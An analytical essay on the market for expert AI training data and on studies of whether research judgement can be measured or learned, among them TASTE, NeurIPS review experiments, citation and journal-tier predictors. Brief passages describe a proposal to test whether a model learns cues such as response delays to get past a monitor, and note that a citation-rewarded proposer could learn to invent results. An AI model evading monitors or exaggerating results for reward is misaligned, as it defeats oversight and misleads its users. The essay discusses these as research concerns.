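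Another of the forecasts is more relevant to the demand for human work. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its services, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remains the main direct cost, it would fall from about two thirds of revenue to 44% at most. Mercor could achieve this without replacing any contractors with AI, for example by selling the same environment to several customers. According to EconoTimes, Forbes has described vendors offering standard datasets in this way.

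### What the experts earn

*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) listed almost 5,000 openings on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Mercor pays its contractors an average of about $133 a day, which is less than three hours of work at $50 an hour, so most of them presumably do this work part-time.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* takes the median advertised rate on each hiring platform and compares platforms within a field:

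| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Pay differs between platforms partly because some hire mostly in countries where wages are low. The median rate for mathematics and science jobs open to US residents is $90. Some offers are much higher. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* also mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. The job board lists advertised rates, and contractors may earn less or not find enough work.

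Chinese platforms pay less. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert offer 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $15 to $74) for a task that can take hours, and keep broad rights to reuse the work, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on reporting by Rest of World. Typical tasks include assessing a company's profitability and drafting legal advice. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in such work.

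These rates seem to follow what people can earn elsewhere, and a radiologist has well-paid alternatives. The advertised rates in mathematics and science are well below the best ones in medicine and finance, though one might expect scientists to be at the top of the table if labs were competing for rare scientific judgement. This is weak evidence, however, because a lab that wanted one of the dozen people who understand some area of geometry would probably email her instead of advertising.

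### Chinese labs as customers

American vendors also sell to Chinese labs, and the usual estimate is that the six largest of these labs spend about $500 million a year with them. Forbes published this figure in August 2026, citing two data entrepreneurs who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes notes that it covers all kinds of data labelling, with no separate amount for environments. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, also drawing on Forbes, reports that AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, and that Chinese labs provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a later Forbes article, reports that Foody, answering criticism from rival vendors, confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. The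 two percentages may cover different periods. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor will open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

According to EconoTimes, analysts at SemiAnalysis believe that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, bought environments from the vendor Surge AI, and that much of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 came from these purchases. The purchases are informative because Chinese labs could try to do without them, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* similarly argues that expert datasets are a large reason why American labs' models keep improving. Neither claim rests on a controlled comparison, and a lab that buys environments usually improves other parts of its training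 at the same time.

### Signs that models are doing the work

According to Foody's November announcement, Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. This shows that Mercor's own staff use models heavily, which isn't surprising for a company whose products include an automated job interview. It doesn't show that models are replacing experts as the source of the data, because the comparison excludes the pay of the 30,000 contractors, who are not employees. That pay was running at well over $1 billion a year by the summer.

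Contractors' own use of AI is more troubling for the labs. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on projects for OpenAI, some of which involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two said colleagues had been fired for using AI. One had used it and shared what appeared to be the resulting termination letter, and another said people use it "all the time". Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

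Reviewers may not catch many of the contractors who submit AI-written work. According to an internal document, reviewers are not supposed to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work, all of which a careful person can avoid. So nobody outside the companies knows how much of the data comes from models, and the companies may not know either.

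When a contractor pastes in a chatbot's verdict without checking it, the lab pays an expert's rate for a label that, by the data-processing inequality, contains no more information about the truth than the chatbot's verdict did. The lab's model may still learn something if the chatbot is a competitor's, but if it is the lab's own, the model is training on its own outputs with no outside check.

A model's answers can pass for an expert's, but this doesn't show that experts are unnecessary. Passing a quick review is a low standard, and the main project Cox describes involves rating ChatGPT's replies to ordinary users, where specialist knowledge often matters little. Bad human data can also look acceptable. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The deliberate choices do more harm because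 they all push the model in the same direction.

### Established practice and frontier judgement

The labs' rising spending on human input is good evidence that it is still worth buying, because they can measure how much a dataset improves a model and have plenty of other uses for the money. This also fits the theory, since a banker's unwritten routine for checking a company's accounts is new information to a model that has only read what bankers publish, even if other bankers know it well.

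Most of what the labs buy appears to be knowledge of this sort. Foody says models lack knowledge of how professionals do a task and how a particular company wants it done, both of which somebody already has. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with a standard list of 923 existing American occupations. It counts 208 as covered, meaning that at least one of the occupation's tasks had five or more benchmark questions. Only 15 of 60 science occupations were covered, so vendors still have plenty to sell. But even complete coverage would only mean that the benchmarks included work people already do.

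A few purchases come closer to frontier judgement. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* listed a Mercor job at $80 to $90 an hour for a geophysicist to design tests from real mineral-exploration data. Nobody can confirm a judgement about where to drill until the drilling is done. The listing doesn't make clear whether the data include drilling results. If they do, the tests could score a model against what was in the ground rather than against the geophysicist's opinion.

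Tencent's request is harder to interpret. According to Roko's Basilisk, the company wanted training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. The last item might include researchers' judgements about which experiments would improve a model, which would fully qualify as frontier judgement. It could equally mean ordinary programming tasks with automatic tests. Academic researchers sometimes buy expert judgement explicitly. Baig and colleagues recruited safety researchers to compare proposals, but their 92 preference pairs are far fewer than Mercor's 1,928 tasks.

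Labs may value research taste highly even though there are no clear commercial examples of them paying outside experts for it. Contracts for training data are mostly confidential, and labs buy from vendors what they don't have in-house. They employ few lawyers or radiologists but many AI researchers, who already choose experiments as part of their jobs. An outside expert would also struggle to judge a lab's next experiment without seeing its previous results, and few labs would show those to a contractor who might soon work for a competitor.

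## Do experts agree enough to teach good research judgement?

If a lab pays outside researchers for their taste and they disagree when asked separately, a reward model trained on their choices will mostly reflect which researchers the lab happened to ask. The most detailed evidence on agreement comes from TASTE, a benchmark for which Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 research proposals. Working alone, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

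### How TASTE collected its labels

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote all the proposals. To produce the questions they would answer, the team gave the model 93 real proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and had it infer a question that might have inspired each one. They added some questions of their own and ended up with 45. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of AI grading, with some human guidance, cut these to three. One of the remaining proposals would test whether a model that has worked inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as response delays, that help it get past the monitor.

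Four researchers scored the proposals in each set of three from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher), and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before both members revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare each researcher with the two "held-out" researchers in the other pair, who had read the same proposals but had not heard the discussion. The table gives the share of comparisons in which both researchers preferred the same proposal.

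| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and filtering for strong confidence alone raised it only to 59%. Combining the two gave 68%, but from only about 60 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points either way. Moderately confident experts agreed 42% of the time, and there is no obvious reason for them to fall below the 50% expected from coin flips. Chance can therefore probably move these figures by about eight points, which is close to the size of the rise from 59% to 68%. More encouragingly, all seven researchers who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion agreed with the held-out researchers more on those than on their solo preferences, though six of the seven had eight such preferences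 or fewer.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and that rested on a gap of at least two points. They also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they capped appearances at ten, leaving 92 pairs. Held-out researchers agreed with the label on 77% of these pairs. For many pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so this estimate often combines scores from two people. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs met that condition.

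The team tested its filters on the same ratings that went into the benchmark, so some of the improvement may be luck that wouldn't recur with new ratings. The labels also come from very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and three supplied 79. A model that predicted every label correctly would mostly have learned the taste of three people, even if colleagues often share it.

### Why the researchers disagreed

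The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by main cause, so each cause's share is approximate.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
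| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Doubt about how far a proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and doubts about the question make up 28%. A lab could avoid many of these by writing clearer proposals and allowing more time. The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it. When Baig and colleagues presented the study on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that nobody could form a considered opinion in ten minutes.

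More time wouldn't have resolved every disagreement. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a project to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest first step. Her partner thought it unoriginal and preferred another proposal. Both understood the project, but they agreed to disagree.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

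Suppose that two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability $a$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If each is right 80% of the time, they agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. To go the other way, from agreement to accuracy, the formula becomes

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2P - 1}}{2}$$

so agreement of 53%, 68% and 77% implies accuracy of about 62%, 80% and 87%. Even the 53%, which looks almost worthless, could come from people who are right more often than they are wrong.

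It isn't clear that filtering the labels helps with training. A label that is right 80% of the time carries about 0.28 bits of information, against 0.04 for one that is right 62% of the time. But the strong-confidence filter kept only 58 of 328 preferences, so the total rose only from about 14 bits to 16. A company with plenty of noisy labels might do as well to keep them all, provided the 53% agreement really is above chance. Clean labels matter more for a test, because a model with good judgement loses marks whenever a label is wrong. If 87% of TASTE's labels are right, a model with perfect judgement would score 87%, and a model that scores 60% is right about 64% of the time.

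All of this assumes that researchers agree because they are right, which the formula doesn't show. Researchers who were each *wrong* 87% of the time would also agree 77% of the time. A more plausible possibility is that they share a mistake. If a false belief misled the whole field on a quarter of the pairs, and researchers were independently right on 81% of the rest, they would still agree 77% of the time but be right only 61% of the time. The ten researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they probably share some beliefs that later experiments will overturn.

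### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' scoring instructions and asked them to predict which proposal in each pair a particular researcher had scored higher. Most did no better than chance. Fable 5, since succeeded by Fable 5.2, came first with 60% correct, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. If all 19 models had guessed independently at random, the best would have reached 60% about half the time.

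Fable 5's result is probably not just luck, because its accuracy rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum. Its accuracy also rose when it scored proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both settings.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the most sensitive models' stated probabilities by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with about four for Fable 5. Models also gave too much weight to the question behind a proposal. Both the models and the researchers were told not to judge how well a proposal answered its question, yet when both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on that judgement, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs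 by an average of 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions and 31% on the 18 from the same question, which rose to 47% with the question hidden. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a model that ignored the question when told to might already match the researchers' judgements much more closely.

The team also asked five of the models which proposal was more novel. Their answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models could apparently identify a quality that the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight in their own preferences.

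Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgements raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on individual researchers' habits, such as that one "clusters at 3". A company that trains a model on a few people's preferences also risks teaching it their habits instead of good judgement, because it is easier to learn that a rater dislikes synthetic data than to learn when synthetic data would ruin an experiment.

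The scores of 77% for people and 60% for models are weaker evidence than they seem that people are better at this. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. Baig and colleagues agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, though they expected a good reasoning model to gain more from extra thinking than from imitating such a discussion. The researchers' solo agreement of 53% isn't a fair comparison either, because it includes all the close calls that the benchmark leaves out.

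### Two committees for every paper

Machine-learning researchers have measured their own consistency on a larger scale. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. For 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Their 77% agreement matches TASTE's figure but is a weaker result. Each committee accepted less than a quarter of the papers, and two committees that picked the same share at random would have agreed on 65%, compared with TASTE's random baseline of 50%. However, the committees had to decide on every paper, while TASTE dropped the difficult comparisons.

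One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 experiment had found the same, so the process had not become noisier even though submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees agreed least about the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers to highlight with talks, and only three were on both lists, barely more than chance would produce. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to buy research taste, because a lab with limited computing power needs to find the few best ideas, not just reject the bad ones.

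Looking back at the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) split each reviewer's score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{shared view of the paper} + \text{reviewer's leniency} + \text{reviewer's own opinion}$$

After they removed the effect of reviewers' leniency, the reviewers' shared view and their individual opinions each accounted for half of the variation in scores. They call the shared part "objective quality", but it would also include any fashion that every reviewer followed. They themselves point out that two committees that simply accepted the papers with the most references would be consistent without being correct.

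The study compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years later, because there is no ground truth for a paper's quality. Among accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that could be traced, the correlation was 0.22, so reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which vary less. Citations are only a proxy for quality, but one rejected paper received more of them than all but two of the accepted papers.

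Reviewers' confidence in their reviews correlated with citations more strongly than their scores did, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both make reviewers confident and attract citations. In TASTE, filtering for strong confidence may likewise select partly for proposals that are easy to understand, rather than for researchers who are good at judging them.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

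Another way to get agreement is to ask an easier question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers subjects such as ethics and AI safety, where many questions have no accessible ground truth. Raters judge how much a particular criticism weakens a position, not whether the position is true. The dataset contains 951 rated criticisms.

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one criticism, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters scored this criticism between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. The human raters gave nearly full marks to a different criticism,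 that the hidden moral claim is in the second premise.

To test their consistency, four people rated the same 52 criticisms, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told to change a rating only for a substantive reason, not just because others disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their last by 0.06 to 0.07. Three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a criticism was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. These figures somewhat overstate the group's consistency, because each person's final ratings are part of the average, and the four main raters had built the dataset together.

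The main rater's results suggest that TASTE's improvement may have come partly from rereading the proposals. Her first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. Before any discussion, she rechecked most of them, with models' ratings for comparison, and the distance fell to 0.077. She felt that the second look had helped much more than the models had. TASTE's researchers got a second look and a conversation at the same time, so nobody knows how much rereading alone helped.

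GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, differed from the final average by 0.169 on the same criticisms. Extended reasoning made little difference across the models tested, and Cooper and colleagues guess that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to this kind of argument. In August 2026, the dataset became the main part of a suite of three benchmarks, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*.

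A lab could apply the approach to research proposals by asking experts whether a specific objection, such as a missing control group, is fatal. Experts would probably agree on this more often than on which of two projects is better. But a project with no fatal flaws may still not be worth three months of work.

### Noise or different knowledge?

A lab can average away disagreement between experts if it is random error, but averaging wastes information if each expert knows something the other doesn't. Suppose one researcher gives a proposal 4, while another gives it 2 because she knows that a different group has already run the experiment. The average is 3, but once she explains, both give it 2, as a fully informed judge would have from the start.

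When Baig and colleagues averaged researchers' strong-confidence scores with their partners' scores, without discussion, agreement with the held-out researchers was 57%. It was 59% without averaging and 68% after discussion. One would expect this if researchers pass on facts when they talk. But there were only 44 comparisons for the averages and 58 for the discussions, so the 11-point difference between them could easily be chance.

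Both NeurIPS and TASTE include clear cases in which experts missed relevant information. Some split decisions at the conference arose because only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work. More often, missed information explained less of the disagreement. When Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper that could have gone either way, 45% supported their own committee's decision and 7% preferred the other's.

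In a related survey, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together and disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. They had presumably read those papers closely and knew most of the same facts about them, so differences in knowledge and careful reading probably don't explain all disagreement between experts. Some of the co-authors' disagreement may be indecision between papers of similar quality, but some is probably a real difference in what they value.

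When raters have different values, hiring more of them leaves those differences in place and produces a reward model with average priorities that perhaps no good researcher holds. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score qualities such as rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the conference decide how to combine the scores. A lab could do the same and choose its own weights instead of inheriting its raters' weights.

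The largest category in TASTE is different expectations about how an experiment will turn out, and it is also the closest to frontier judgement. If a lab has two experts talk until they agree, both might settle on the wrong prediction. The lab could instead record their predictions separately and run the experiment, which would show whose judgement to trust next time.

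## Can research judgement be learned from the published record?

Scientists have already left a record of many of their judgements, so AI developers don't have to ask experts for every one. Researchers choose which papers to cite, editors decide which to accept, and experiments show which methods work better. Developers can turn this record into hundreds of thousands of labelled examples without hiring anyone. Models trained on these examples learn to predict these outcomes, sometimes better than experts can. But citation counts, editors' decisions and experimental results measure different things, and a model that predicts one of them well may still be a poor guide to what to research next.

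### Predicting citations

Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million preprints from before 2025. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, since citation rates differ between fields and older papers have had longer to gather citations. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the difference was at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total. This gave 720,341 pairs, five sixths of them in physics.

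*Scientific Judge* is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out some reasoning and predicts which has more citations. In training, it makes eight attempts at each pair, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones. In one test pair, published a week apart in July 2025, one paper introduced a reinforcement learning algorithm and the other a method for generating varied training instructions. The judge correctly picked the algorithm paper. Its written reasoning was that optimisation methods stay useful longer than data-generation methods, which change quickly.

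The scoring is stricter than it looks. The model sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it is right both times. If it gives the same verdict in both orders on a share $c$ of the pairs, and is right on a share $a$ of those, then

$$\text{score} = c \times a$$

A model that guesses at random each time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A model that always picks the first paper scores zero, and the smallest untrained model scored close to that, at 5.3%. A model that chooses consistently but with no better than chance accuracy scores 50%.

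On 1,000 test pairs, training on citation data raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any such training, a difference of 11 pairs. The training let a fairly small model catch up with a leading one, but the leading one had apparently learned much the same skill from ordinary text. The test was also fairly easy compared with ranking two highly cited papers, because one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more.

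### Later papers, new fields and peer review

A model can also do well on a test like this because the answers were in its training data. Pretraining data covers much of the web, including text that shows which papers became famous. This is called *leakage*, and the usual defence is a time split, in which developers train on papers up to some date and test on later ones. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on papers from 2025. Some had appeared before the release of their starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3, so the team also reported results for papers that appeared after that release. The table gives the 30-billion-weight model's scores on these and other tests.

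| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from before 2025 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers newer than the starting model | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Conference review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The third row is good evidence against leakage, because Qwen3 can't have been trained on papers that did not exist when it was released. However, Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its citations over all future years, and these papers were only seven to eleven months old when the team collected their citation counts.

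The judge's skill only partly carried over to new fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, while the version also trained on physics reached 81.2%. In biology, which neither version was trained on, the table shows an improvement of nine pairs.

The 88.5% score on peer review is the highest and probably the least informative. Tong and colleagues drew those pairs from the top- and bottom-rated tenths of submissions to a machine-learning conference, and kept only papers on which reviewers were confident and largely agreed. Ratings within a pair typically differed by six points on a ten-point scale. These pairs don't test the harder task of choosing among strong papers, where human reviewers disagree most.

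### Taste or fashion?

A mediocre paper can get more citations than a better one because its subject is popular or its author is famous. Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest versions of this problem. They made 541 pairs of papers in which the same computer scientist had worked on both, in the same subfield and the same three months, and another 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge has learned more than which authors and topics are popular.

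Fashion can be more specific than a topic, though. Two papers on the same problem may differ mainly in whether they use that year's most popular technique. Tong and colleagues present the result on media attention as evidence that the judge's skill is general, but they also note that the score measures attention, not scientific quality. A judge that had learned only what is fashionable would have improved on that test too.

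Other benchmarks share the problem. TastyBench, which separates strategic from tactical taste, also uses citations as a proxy. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) covers six disciplines and scores papers with an index built from bibliographic data. Most of the ten models tested did better when they could look up such data, as one would expect whether or not the index measures taste.

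### Rewarding a model for promising ideas

Tong and colleagues then used their judge to train a second model, *Scientific Thinker*, to propose research. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, it writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training it wrote eight proposals for each of 4,000 papers, and the judge compared all 28 pairs of proposals for each paper. Each proposal's reward was the fraction of the other seven that it beat.

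The team tested the result by having the trained and untrained versions each propose a follow-up to each of 200 papers. Three leading language models then voted on which proposal would earn more citations. The trained version won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% for papers published after the training period. Much of this improvement did not come from citation data, because a Thinker trained with an ordinary, untrained model as the judge still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its contests. Training a model on one language model's preferences apparently makes other language models more likely to prefer its proposals.

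Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no person judged these proposals and that nobody carried them out. The reward is also a problem, because the judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results. Scientific Thinker writes abstracts for experiments that nobody has run, so they can include excellent results that are invented. A large reported improvement may well predict citations when it is real, but rewarding an invented one would only teach the model to exaggerate.

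### Learning from editors

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that citations are the wrong signal for a different reason. Citations build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige, so they are not what an editor sees when deciding whether an idea deserves attention. The researchers trained models on editors' decisions instead. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model reduced each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. The task is to name the tier of the journal that published the article from the pitch. One pitch proposes to test whether job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs seem more or less employable than those who list volleyball.

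The management test contained 120 pitches, 30 from each tier. Guessing gives 25%, and so does putting every pitch in the same tier.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best frontier model | 38.8% |
| Editors and board members, average individual | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
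| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The winning model was a version of Qwen3 with only four billion weights. Training it on 4,479 labelled pitches took about an hour on a single processor.

The editors' score partly reflects how little time and help they had. The 48 editors and board members typically spent about two minutes on each pitch, and each pitch received about three ratings on average. Gong and colleagues excluded the 31 pitches with tied votes.

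The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of being the only judge to have seen thousands of examples of where the boundaries between tiers lie. The editors roughly agreed on the ranking but drew the boundaries in different places. Many of the frontier models used little of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier.

A simpler test avoids this problem by asking which of two pitches comes from the higher tier, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after, while GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but by much less than the 28-point gap in the main test suggests. Much of that gap seems to come from knowing how to use the four labels. The pairwise result would matter more to a lab that wants to pick the better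 of two ideas.

### Economics, and the problem of telltale topics

The method also worked in seven other social sciences. In economics, the best fine-tuned model put 69.5% of 200 pitches in the right tier, compared with 44.5% for the best frontier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top tier is the five journals that economists in every subfield regard as the best, so the labels in economics are probably cleaner than those in fields where journal rankings are less settled. The fine-tuned models' best scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

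Gong and colleagues used only articles published after June 2025, to limit leakage. This safeguard is weaker in economics than in other fields, because economists usually circulate working papers long before a journal publishes them. Leakage may be one reason Gemini did better in economics than in any other field. But it would help frontier models as much as fine-tuned ones, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

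A more serious worry is that the subject of a pitch can give away the journal. In sociology, for example, the journal lists include titles on tourism and hospitality, so a model could learn where pitches about hotels tend to appear without judging whether they are any good. Gong and colleagues also ran checks without such journals, and they reply that if surface cues were enough, untrained models would not score close to chance. This isn't a full answer, because an untrained model doesn't know which subjects go with which tier and would learn this through fine-tuning.

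Two of their other tests are more informative. When they cut each pitch to two or three sentences, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a much smaller version, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. In the second test, models trained only on management averaged between 32% and 38% in the other fields. The larger model had learned something that still applies when the wording changes, but most of what the models learned seems to apply only to management.

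Even the "limited" pitches come from articles that a journal accepted. The models had no examples of ideas that no journal would publish, or that researchers abandoned before writing anything. A system that generates thousands of proposals will produce many of both.

### Ideas that look good until someone tries them

Citation judges and journal judges both assess an idea from a short description, which can be misleading. Si and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for the same ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. Before the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI-written ideas at 6.0 out of 10 and that of the human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, the human ideas still scored 4.8, but the AI ideas fell to 4.1. For the AI ideas, reviewers' excitement before the experiments was negatively correlated with their excitement afterwards.

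The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Once they had results, they based their scores on those and noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that they had overlooked in the proposals. One AI proposal had impressed a reviewer because it promised ratings from native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a planned human study in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Leaving out those six doesn't change the overall result.

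To keep a judge from learning the reviewers' optimism, developers need labels that come from experiments.

### Predicting which method wins

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took such labels from conference papers. In a typical example, the model reads descriptions of two methods for jailbreaking a chatbot and predicts which one succeeds more often. Both methods come from the same paper so that their results are comparable, and the winner is the one that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that searches for related papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that students had checked by hand. Each pair included at least one idea from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. The search tool excluded papers from after that date.

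Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but they used the same strict scoring as Tong and colleagues, so a model that scored 52% could still have some ability. For example, if GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in both orders on 80% of the pairs, it was right on about 65% of those.

To compare the model with people, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the model was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the verdicts of the best researcher on each topic, whom the team picked after seeing the scores, would have raised the human total to just 27.

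Forty-five pairs are too few to show that the model is better, since a gap of seven could be luck. But the experts did very badly. Individual researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Wen and colleagues compare the 75% to the consistency of conference reviewing. In TASTE, researchers working alone also agreed little more often than chance, but vague criteria may have been to blame there, whereas here the experts couldn't predict the answer to a question that had a definite one.

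### Shortcuts and missing failures

Published pairs are biased towards the newer idea, because authors seldom write up a new method that loses to the old ones. A model could therefore score well simply by picking whichever idea is newer. Wen and colleagues found that the model did about equally well when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas didn't mislead it either. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut led to the right answer and 68.5% where it led to the wrong one, so the model makes some use of such features but doesn't depend on them.

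These checks still use ideas that made it into a paper, so Wen and colleagues turned to the projects from Si's study, whose results nobody had published. They paired each idea with the standard method it was meant to beat, which left 33 pairs after they dropped ties. The model was right on 21 of them (63.6%).

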